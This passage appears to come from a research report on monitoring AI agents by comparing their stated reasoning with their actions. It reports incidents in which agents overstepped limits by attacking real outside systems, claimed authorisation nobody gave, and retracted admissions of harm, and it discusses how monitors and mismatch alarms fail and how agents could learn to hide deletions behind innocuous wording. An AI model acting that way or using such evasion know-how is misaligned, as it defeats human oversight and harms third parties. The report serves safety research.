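On the other five tasks, the scores changed less or followed no consistent pattern. Across all the tasks, the changes in score were not significantly related to changes in accuracy or reasoning length. In the examples Wang and colleagues examined, a model with more loops more often treated the user's guess as a check on its own work, or didn't mention it.

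A comparison between different models showed no sign that looping alone makes reasoning less informative. Nanbeige4.2-3B, which uses its layers twice, averaged 81.35% under normal conditions, while the models without loops averaged between 67.18% and 76.92%. Because the models also differed in training and ability, and all the looped models were small, the study provides little evidence about what caused the change in Astra.

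Averages over many tasks can hide cases where reading the reasoning fails entirely. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues collected nine such tasks in *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, and one of their main categories is predicting a model's future actions. Human reviewers and leading language models with specially tuned prompts often did no better than chance. A well-prompted reader can therefore fail to predict an action even with the full reasoning. The researchers looked for difficult cases, so their results don't measure how often reading fails in ordinary use.

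### How much a monitor should see

A monitor with more information can perform worse than one with less. Researchers tested this on agents that had to complete an ordinary task and, in some runs, a harmful second one. The tasks were long personal-assistant jobs, machine-learning projects, and single-step programming problems. The researchers compared a method called extract-and-evaluate with monitors that saw only the actions, only the reasoning, or both.

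This method divides the work between two models, an extractor and an evaluator. The extractor reads all the reasoning and actions, checks them for anything suspicious, and copies out the supporting passages without giving a score. The evaluator scores the run using only those passages and a description of the agent's main task.

For example, if the invoice agent had written a page of reasoning and then deleted the backups, the extractor might pass on the sentence "I'll delete the backups folder" and the call that followed. The evaluator would receive these with the request to archive last year's invoices, but not the rest of the page, which might contain several plausible reasons for the deletion.

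The method helped most on the single-step programming problems. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles and false alarms limited to 1% of harmless runs, it detected sabotage at a rate 16.8 percentage points higher than the next-best method. Replacing only the evaluator with the stronger GPT-4.1 increased the advantage to 31.5 points. This added little cost because the evaluator reads only short excerpts.

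Across eight combinations of monitor and setting, extract-and-evaluate did best in seven. Giving the monitor the full reasoning and actions worked best only for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the personal-assistant tasks. Giving it only the actions worked worst in five combinations and best in none. So the study supports monitoring the reasoning, but not giving all of it to the model that makes the judgement.

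The researchers' explanation is that the agents often discussed the harmful task openly in their reasoning and sometimes quoted their instructions for it. This led monitors to conclude that the user had asked for the task, which made it seem acceptable, even though they could also see the user's actual request. The same openness would make the agent's next action easy to predict.

Extraction can fail for the same reason. On the personal-assistant tasks, the extractor sometimes accepted the agent's justification and left out the most suspicious passages. The researchers don't yet recommend the method for practical use. They tested it on runs of about 1,000 to 40,000 tokens, which are short by current standards.

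The study also qualifies OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning makes detection easier. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught 61.7% of subtle sabotage cases when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mode was off, and 20.0% when it was on. The records were about ten times longer with reasoning mode on, and the monitor had trouble finding the relevant parts. However, models that reasoned at length were easier to monitor when each model was paired with the monitoring method that worked best for it.

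### What the reasoning contained in real incidents

Companies now run monitors of this kind on working agents. OpenAI monitors all internal and customer use of Astra with tools, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The monitor reads the agent's reasoning along with its actions and their results. Incidents in which agents have attacked real systems give some idea of what such a monitor would find.

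In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computers. Each model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic was assessing its own models, and METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

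Anthropic examined three incidents in depth. The excerpts it published suggest that the models wrote fairly openly about what they were doing, but it didn't measure how often they stated their next action in their reasoning. The table also shows whether a new monitor that reads reasoning would have detected each incident.

| Model | What it wrote | What it got wrong | Monitor's result |
|---|---|---|---|
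| Claude Mythos 5 | It considered uploading a package to a public software repository | It took the real internet for a simulation | Missed |
| Internal research model | It described nearby machines as targets for other competitors | The machines belonged to unrelated outsiders | Caught |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It planned to search a website that it called real | It assumed that it had permission | Caught |

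#### A predictable upload and a mistaken premise

Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious package that its target would install. Early on, the model noticed signs that it was on the real internet. In its next piece of reasoning, it wrote that uploading the package to the real repository would be an attack and not okay, but then decided that it was probably in a simulation. It took more than a thousand further actions to get the package published, and 15 outside systems installed it.

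A reader that followed the agent's plan could have predicted the upload long before it happened. To recognise the upload as harmful, the reader also had to reject the agent's view that its environment was simulated. The agent's reasoning led Anthropic's monitor to accept that view and conclude that nobody was coming to harm, much as the sabotaging agents' explanations led monitors to conclude that users had approved the second task.

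The tool results contained evidence against that view. Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding context, and they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified signs of the real internet in its reasoning at only 1% of its actions. A monitor that examined the tool results without the agent's interpretation might therefore have done better, although Anthropic didn't report testing one.

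The model's written doubts also predicted its actions poorly. Anthropic returned to a point just before the model committed to the upload and added evidence that the environment was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of responses, up from about 11%. But it took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time with or without the added evidence. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

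The model's answers to follow-up questions were inconsistent. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to the upload, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might, though in the original run it had carried on. By the time it published the package, the share was close to zero. When Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, the model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%.

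#### A rare decision to stop

The internal research model attacked several outside systems, then recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. When Anthropic ran the model again from the same point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. Even for a reader who knew what the model had just learned, the best prediction would have been that it would continue, which was wrong for the original run.

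Reasoning about the company made the outcome much easier to predict. The model always backed off when Anthropic began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, and never did when the opening statement was that the internet was simulated. As in the file-lock experiments, a firm conclusion in the reasoning largely determined the action, and the facts that should have supported that conclusion had much less effect.

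#### Permission that nobody had given

Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found the website of a real company, whose name was nearly identical to the fictional target's. It wrote that it would check the site for clues or a list of users, then downloaded and modified user records. A reader of its reasoning could have foreseen the attack and seen that the target was real.

When Anthropic reran key moments, the model's reasoning raised ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of cases. When asked directly, the model said in 75% of answers that it was authorised. Anthropic then asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, and the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. A monitor that relied on the agent expressing doubt would have found almost nothing, so it had to apply its own standard.

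Anthropic also tested other safeguards on the incidents. Its new real-time monitors, which can block actions, caught the behaviour reliably. Claude Fable 5's classifiers for cyberattacks would have blocked all three main incidents, and the classifiers that check autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. These systems differ in more than whether they read reasoning, so their results are not a controlled comparison with the monitor that missed Mythos 5's behaviour. Anthropic ran all these tests after it knew what had gone wrong.

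#### Similar attacks in simulated exercises

Mythos 5 was also involved in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access and was running it without its usual cyber safeguards. The model then took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet.

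Anthropic later built simulated exercises that recreate elements of this incident and the others. In one of them, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so the results may not carry over to real systems. A monitor still can't take such a statement as evidence that an action is harmless, because Mythos 5 also wrote that its environment was simulated while it was attacking real systems.

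The UK institute also tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises, which OpenAI describes in the system card. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. In a set of runs where such attacks were more likely, Astra always considered the scope in its reasoning but still often went beyond it. A monitor that predicted Astra would stay in scope whenever its reasoning mentioned the limits would often have been wrong.

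## Using a failed prediction as an alarm

Developers could use failed predictions as a tripwire, a rule that raises an alarm or pauses the agent when a measured signal crosses a threshold. Unlike a monitor, a program that checks for failed predictions doesn't need a standard of acceptable behaviour. No published experiment appears to have directly tested a tripwire in which a second model predicts each action from the agent's reasoning and each failed prediction raises an alarm. The arguments for and against it rely on arithmetic and on systems that use some of the same parts.

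### From a prediction to a decision

The procedure starts as in the invoice example. The software holds back the agent's call while the reader makes its prediction, and then scores how unexpected the executed action a was:

surprise = −log P(a | c, H, o)

As before, c is the reasoning, H the history and o the observation. Surprise is zero for an action the reader was certain of, and it rises as the probability the reader gave the action falls. Suppose the agent wrote, "I'll move invoices_2025 into the archive." The table shows how the software might respond to three calls, with invented probabilities and thresholds of 2 and 5 nats.

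| Executed action | Reader's probability | Surprise | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| `move_file` into the archive | 0.95 | 0.05 nats | Allow |
| `copy_file` into the archive | 0.04 | 3.2 nats | Ask again |
| `delete_file` on the folder | 0.001 | 6.9 nats | Pause |

The simplest response to a failed prediction is to give the same reasoning to a second reader, in case the first misunderstood it. The software can also discard the call and have the agent choose again from the same reasoning, which may correct a slip. Asking the agent to explain itself is riskier, because the agent may write new reasoning that fits the call it already made. The reader would then predict that call and clear the alarm, even though the call had not changed.

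Pausing means holding the call until a person decides, which usually isn't possible for tools that run on a provider's servers.

High surprise can also come from an ordinary choice among many options. If the agent writes that it will search for emails about the budget, the reader might give each of 20 possible queries a probability of 5%. The surprise is then 3.0 nats whichever query the agent picks. Subtracting the reader's expected surprise at that step, known as its entropy, leaves only the surprise beyond the reader's own uncertainty. In this example, the resulting score is zero.

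The probability is hard to estimate. A language model's probability for a whole call is the product of its probabilities for each token, so a long argument or a differently written path lowers the probability without changing what the call does. A developer could instead have the reader predict the call 20 times and count how many predictions match under a chosen rule. But 20 predictions can't distinguish an action with a 1% probability from one with a 0.01% probability.

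### One surprising step or a long decline

An alarm on a single step can stop a deletion before it happens. One bad step hardly changes the average over many steps, so an alarm on that average usually won't catch the deletion in time. It can detect slower changes, such as an agent losing track of its task or its reasoning becoming a poorer guide to its actions after a model update.

A standard method for this is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It adds up the surprise s at each step, minus an allowance k, and never lets the total fall below zero:

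Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k)

Suppose the allowance is 0.5 nats and the alarm sounds when the total reaches 8. If the reader gives each of the agent's actions a probability of 0.3, no single step stands out, but each one adds 0.7 nats to the total and the alarm sounds at the twelfth. A lone `delete_file` call with a surprise of 6.9 nats would add only 6.4 and wouldn't set it off. A developer who wants to detect both gradual drift and single surprising actions needs a separate threshold for single steps.

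In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) applied this method to an agent that operates a desktop computer, but replaced a reader's surprise with other signals. These included the number of tokens the agent wrote, how often it used phrases such as "not working", and how much the next screen differed from what successful runs would suggest. They set the threshold using only successful runs, so that, with 95% confidence, at most a chosen share of successful runs would cause a false alarm.

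With that share set at 10%, the alarm caught 42.3% of the 71 failed runs, typically 31 steps before the end. It also went off in 6.6% of successful runs. On held-out runs, it caught 41% of failures, compared with 34% for an alarm based on token count alone. The agent's own reports were much less useful, since 64 of the 71 failed runs ended with a claim of success.

Kumar and colleagues also tried a crude measure of mismatch when scoring finished runs. It counted the steps where the agent wrote that something wasn't working or needed a new approach, then repeated one of its last three actions. Adding this and two related signals to run length raised the AUROC only from 0.794 to 0.797. The probabilities the agent's model gave its own tokens added nothing beyond length. These measures differ from a reader's surprise, but both results are reasons to compare any new alarm with a simple count of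 tokens or steps.

The alarm mainly caught long, unproductive runs. It missed every failure on media-player and document tasks, where the agent usually finished quickly and confidently with the wrong result. Switching to a stronger planning model tripled the false-alarm rate, so a threshold set for one model can't simply be reused for another.

An alarm also has to trigger a response that helps. In reruns of 70 failed tasks, a stronger model stepped in only when the alarm sounded, which happened on 38 tasks. The agent succeeded on 23 of the 70. It also succeeded on 23 when the stronger model was the planner from the start on all 70.

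### Predictable harm and harmless surprises

Combining whether the reader predicted an action with whether the action is harmful gives four cases.

| | Harmless action | Harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted** | The agent announces that it will archive the invoices and does so | The agent announces that it will delete the backups and does so |
| **Not predicted** | The agent announces a folder listing but runs a search | The agent announces a move to the archive but moves the folder to the trash |

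A mismatch alarm goes off only for the cases in the bottom row. It catches the move to the trash, but it also needlessly interrupts the search and misses the deletion of the backups.

The software therefore also needs a monitor to check for harm. It makes sense to check the implied action as soon as the reader predicts it, and the agent's actual action before it runs. If the agent writes that it will delete something several steps later, checking the implied action gives a person more time to step in. This check also catches an agent that plans a harmful action but gets the path wrong, and that might succeed on its next attempt.

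The mismatch alarm would be unnecessary if a check on executed actions caught every harm. It helps when the call alone doesn't reveal the harm. For example, moving a folder to `/finance/trash` may be routine housekeeping, and only the agent's stated plan shows if something has gone wrong.

*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gives some indication of how often harmful actions contradict what the agent writes, though the frequency is still uncertain. It tested 30 models on harmful workplace requests, such as setting a hiring filter to show only men, and gave them tools for carrying out the requests. In 16,822 cases, a model responded with a tool call that contained substantive arguments. A language-model judge labelled 86.19% of these as plain compliance and 8.57% as a harmful call accompanied by a refusal or an objection. In one case of the second kind, Qwen3-14B attempted a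 bribe while objecting that it was illegal.

So only about one harmful case in eleven contradicted the accompanying text. The share varied widely by model, reaching 59% for Llama-4-Scout. One of the researchers checked 83 cases by hand and agreed with only two-thirds of the judge's labels for this kind of contradiction. The judge also read the model's final message rather than its reasoning before the call. Users had asked for the harm in every case, which probably made open compliance more common than it would be when an agent exceeds its instructions. But the agents in the cybersecurity incidents described earlier also wrote down much of what they were about to do.

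### How many alarms would be genuine

Even a low mismatch rate produces many alarms over a long run. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, DeepSeek-Reasoner departed from its stated poker decision 1.4% of the time. If every step has that chance of a harmless mismatch, and the steps are independent of one another, the probability of at least one false alarm in a 50-step run is

1 − (1 − 0.014)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.51

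About half of all ordinary runs would therefore set off the alarm. The 1.4% figure is favourable because it relies on the poker agent's decision line. If a phone agent's mismatch rate is 11.5%, which is a rough estimate, 99.8% of 50-step runs would contain at least one mismatch.

Real mismatches probably come in clusters. Bouzenia and Pradel, for instance, found them more often in coding agents' failed runs. At the same overall rate, clustering would leave more runs with no alarm and more with several.

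Few alarms would be genuine if harmful steps were rare. Suppose that one step in 100,000 is harmful and half of all harmful steps cause a mismatch. In 200,000 steps, there would be about 2,800 false alarms and, on average, two harmful steps, one of which would be missed. If each alarm took a person one minute to review, catching one harmful step would take about 47 hours.

A better reader can improve these odds much more by reducing harmless mismatches than by catching more harmful steps. If every harmful step caused a mismatch, one alarm in 1,400 would be genuine, only twice the earlier proportion. Cutting harmless mismatches from 1.4% to 0.014% would raise the figure to about one in 29.

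Waiting for several mismatches also reduces false alarms. Under the same assumption of independence, only 3.3% of 50-step runs would contain three or more. But this rule would let a single unannounced deletion through.

#### Sorting by severity

A developer could instead pause the agent only when a mismatch involves a consequential action, such as deleting a file, sending a message or making a payment. Suppose that 5% of ordinary steps are consequential, whether or not they cause a mismatch, and that 90% of harmful steps are consequential. The table compares three rules over 100,000 steps, again assuming independence.

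| Pause on | Alarms | Harmful steps caught, on average | Alarms per harmful step caught | 50-step runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every mismatch | 1,400 | 0.5 | 2,800 | 51% |
| Every consequential action | 5,000 | 0.9 | 5,600 | 92% |
| Consequential mismatches only | 70 | 0.45 | 160 | 3.4% |

Combining the two conditions cuts the work per harmful step caught about 18-fold compared with pausing on every mismatch, but it misses more than half of the harmful steps, including the predictable ones. A company might reasonably send the 70 consequential mismatches to a person and have a second model check the other consequential actions. The result depends heavily on the invented 5%. An agent that mostly sends emails would take consequential actions far more often, and sorting by severity would help much less.

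A program can identify the type of a mismatch more easily than its severity. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) distinguishes a call to the wrong tool, a call with the wrong arguments, an announced call that never happens, and a call that nothing in the context explains. If an agent announces a call and makes it later in the same turn, that doesn't count as a mismatch, though a check that compares one step at a time would raise a false alarm.

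But these types are a poor guide to severity. Calling the wrong tool may be harmless, as when an agent runs a search instead of listing a folder, while one wrong argument can send a payment to a stranger. Skipping an announced call usually does no damage, unless the call was meant to make a backup before a deletion.

### Alarms based on other predictions

Some defences against prompt injection already treat an unexpected tool call as a reason to investigate, but they don't base their predictions on the agent's current reasoning. This matters because planted instructions can change that reasoning too. If an email leads the agent to write "I should forward these invoices to the auditor at this address", a reader will predict the forwarding and find no mismatch.

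#### Predicting from the user's request

*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) has a separate model predict the necessary tool calls from the user's request and the list of tools. This planner never reads emails, web pages or other outside material, so instructions planted there can't affect its predictions. The system allows a call that exactly matches a prediction and blocks any call to a tool the planner didn't list. If the tool matches but the arguments differ, another model uses the user's request, the predicted calls and the agent's reasoning to decide whether the difference is harmless, as when the planner writes a date as "last_week" and the agent writes "lastweek".

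Exact matching alone stopped every attack in a benchmark of 1,054 cases, but it raised false alarms in 27.00% of harmless cases in one part of the benchmark and 38.01% in the other. Adding the model that examines differences reduced these rates to 0.97% and 3.28%, and the attacks still failed. So most of the false alarms came from calls that did the right thing in a slightly different form. Gong and Deng had told the agent to carry out any command it found in a tool's output, which made the attacks easier than usual.

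The second check has a possible weakness. Gong and Deng's verifier reads the agent's reasoning, but they warn that planted instructions can corrupt that reasoning. An attacker might therefore get the agent to write a convincing excuse for a changed argument.

#### Predicting one step ahead

The user's request often doesn't contain enough information to predict the steps of a long task. Each time the agent calls a tool, *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has it name one to three tools it is likely to use next. The agent makes this forecast before it receives the result of the current call, so instructions planted in that result can't influence the forecast. If the agent then calls a tool outside the forecast, the system investigates but doesn't immediately block the call.

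The investigation looks for text in earlier tool results that could have caused the unexpected choice. It finds the five passages most relevant to the call and hides them one at a time. Another model measures how much each omission reduces the probability of the unexpected tool relative to the most likely tool in the forecast. In simplified form, the score for a passage s is

Δ(s) = [log P(unexpected) − log P(forecast)] with s − [log P(unexpected) − log P(forecast)] without s

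A positive score means the passage favoured the unexpected tool. A verifier then decides whether such a passage contains a malicious instruction. If it does, the system removes the passage and has the agent choose again; otherwise, the call goes ahead.

On AgentDyn, a benchmark of long tasks, this reduced the success rate of attacks from 51.07% to 2.14%. The agent completed 47.50% of users' tasks under attack, up from 35.36% without the defence. However, the average time per task roughly doubled to 106 seconds.

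The forecasts were often wrong even without an attack. By the paper's measure, they were correct in 59% to 72% of such cases, depending on the agent's model, while plans for the whole task were correct in only 10% to 16%. Blocking every unexpected tool would therefore have stopped a lot of legitimate work. The attack rate was low because of how the system responded to failed forecasts and because it checked tool arguments separately. Without that check, attacks on one set of tasks succeeded 24.5% of the time instead of 3.0%, because an attacker can leave the expected tool in place and change only the address or the command.

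### Robots that check their movements against their plans

*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, a system for simulated robot arms that is the closest working example of comparing reasoning with action. The robot's model writes a short plan, such as picking up a can of soup, and then generates movements. Even when the plan is right, the arm may pick up the cream cheese instead.

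SEAL has the model generate up to ten sequences of movements for the same plan and runs each in a simulator. GPT-4o receives the written plan and pictures of the start of the task and the simulated result, then judges whether the result fulfils the plan. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes. Because the system compares the plan with an action's predicted outcome, it doesn't have to match the plan to individual movements.

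On familiar tasks, the robot succeeded 94% to 97% of the time. On tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways, considering ten candidates instead of one raised success by 15%. When the experimenters changed the camera's viewpoint and the background, SEAL still did better than the other systems they tested, but its success rate fell to 45%.

SEAL uses a failed match to choose a different action, and Wu and colleagues didn't measure how well a failed match would work as an alarm. If all ten candidates failed, it would be sensible for the robot to stop and ask for help. In the real world, the system would need a learned model of the robot's surroundings or a detailed digital copy of them, and errors in either could cause false alarms. GPT-4o also misjudged some scenes with hidden objects or fine contact between the gripper and an object. Since SEAL checks only whether the result fits the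 plan, it would help a robot carry out a harmful plan as reliably as a harmless one.

### Detectors that judge the run as a whole

In an earlier system, InferAct, a model infers the agent's task from its actions and their results, without its reasoning, whereas a reader uses the reasoning to predict the next action. The model then checks whether completing the inferred task would also fulfil the user's request (Fang, Zhu and Gurevych, *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents*, 2024). In one shopping example, the user wanted blackout shades measuring 66 by 66 inches and the agent had selected a custom size, so the system alerted a person before the purchase.

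InferAct ran only before actions that the researchers had marked as critical, such as pressing "Buy Now" or heating an object in a simulated kitchen. It had the best overall detection score in 8 of 9 combinations of task and model. But the published results imply that, with GPT-4 Turbo, only about 71% of alerts were correct on the shopping tasks and 44% on the household tasks. In one household task, the agent had correctly heated an apple and put it in the fridge, but GPT-4 Turbo flagged a possible error because the apple might have needed slicing first. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

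More recent detectors learn from examples of normal and faulty runs. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to read an agent's reasoning, actions and observations, decide whether something had gone wrong, and identify the first faulty step so that the agent could go back and try again. They created the faulty runs by altering good ones. In some, they changed the action to use the wrong tool or invalid arguments, which probably created mismatches with the reasoning, but they didn't report separately how many of those mismatches the detector caught.

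The detector had a precision of 82.90% and a recall of 82.49%. It correctly located and described the error in 53.75% of cases, up from 5.54% for the same model before training. Half of the test runs were faulty, so the precision and recall work out to false alarms on about 17% of normal runs. But if only one run in 100 were faulty, about one alarm in 21 would be genuine at the same detection and false alarm rates.

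Other detectors don't need the agent's reasoning. Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, trained a small network to judge whether a list of actions suits the task and follows a sensible order. It took 32 milliseconds per run, while language-model judges took more than half a second. Its F1 score fell from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of more than ten, where false alarms are most likely to accumulate.

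In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) used a company's logs to learn the usual order of tool calls and the conditions for making them. For example, a medical assistant should analyse a patient's symptoms before recommending a department, and shouldn't send someone with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic. In a test at a technology company, the system caught 132 of 140 planted changes to an agent's normal sequence of calls. The researchers used logs because companies often can't obtain an agent's internal reasoning.

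The table shows which of these systems compare an agent's reasoning with its actions.

| System | What it compares | Does it compare reasoning with action? |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Written plan and simulated result | Yes |
| PlanGuard | Call and calls predicted from the user's request | Only when the arguments differ |
| TrajAD | Whole run and learned examples of faults | Not as a separate check |
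| CURA | Screen, timing and wording with those of successful runs | Only in its score for finished runs |
| ActGuard | Tool called and the agent's earlier forecast | No |
| InferAct | Task inferred from actions and the user's task | No |
| Trajectory Guard | List of actions and the task | No |
| TraceAegis | Tool calls and patterns in past logs | No |

### How training changes what a match means

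If a developer rewards the agent whenever a reader correctly predicts its action, the agent can earn more reward by following its plans more reliably, which is the intended result. It can also write plans that justify actions it already favours, a risk Cai and colleagues warned about when agreement is rewarded, or choose routine actions because they are easier to predict. All three raise the share of correct predictions, so a correct prediction is less reassuring after such training.

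The tests described earlier can help tell these changes apart. If the agent has become more routine, a reader given only the context will also predict its actions better. If the agent is following its plans more closely, replacing a plan should change the agent's action more often than before.

Choosing among actions while the agent runs, as SEAL does, avoids this pressure because it doesn't change the model. But it removes mismatches from the record of executed actions, so a developer who wants to know whether the model is getting worse at following its plans would need to record the rejected candidates too.

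Rewards that act directly on the reasoning can do more damage. Baker and colleagues found that penalising an agent for reasoning about cheating can teach it to cheat without mentioning it. The risk is greatest when the rewards conflict. If an agent is rewarded for freeing disk space and penalised for writing about deletions, it can get the reward and avoid the penalty by writing "I'll tidy up the old folder" and then calling `delete_file`. A reward for writing in English doesn't create this conflict, because the agent can still describe the deletion plainly.

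At first, a mismatch alarm might work well on the agent that writes that it is tidying up. The reader would predict a move, so the deletion would set off the alarm, while a monitor looking for mentions of deletion would find none. But if the developer retrained the reader on the agent's logs to reduce false alarms, the reader could learn that this agent usually deletes a folder after writing "tidy up". It would then predict the deletion, and the alarm would no longer go off. Keeping an older copy of the reader running would help, because a drop in that copy's accuracy would show that the agent's words had changed their meaning.

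Kumar and colleagues recommend never training an agent against the system that monitors it. Such training could teach the agent to evade their alarm by avoiding certain phrases and keeping its runs short. It could also teach the agent to evade a mismatch alarm by accurately announcing every harmful action, which would leave the harm check as the only defence. Developers could train an agent this way by accident if they remove every run with an alarm from the next model's training data, because this favours any behaviour that doesn't set off the alarm, including harmful behaviour.
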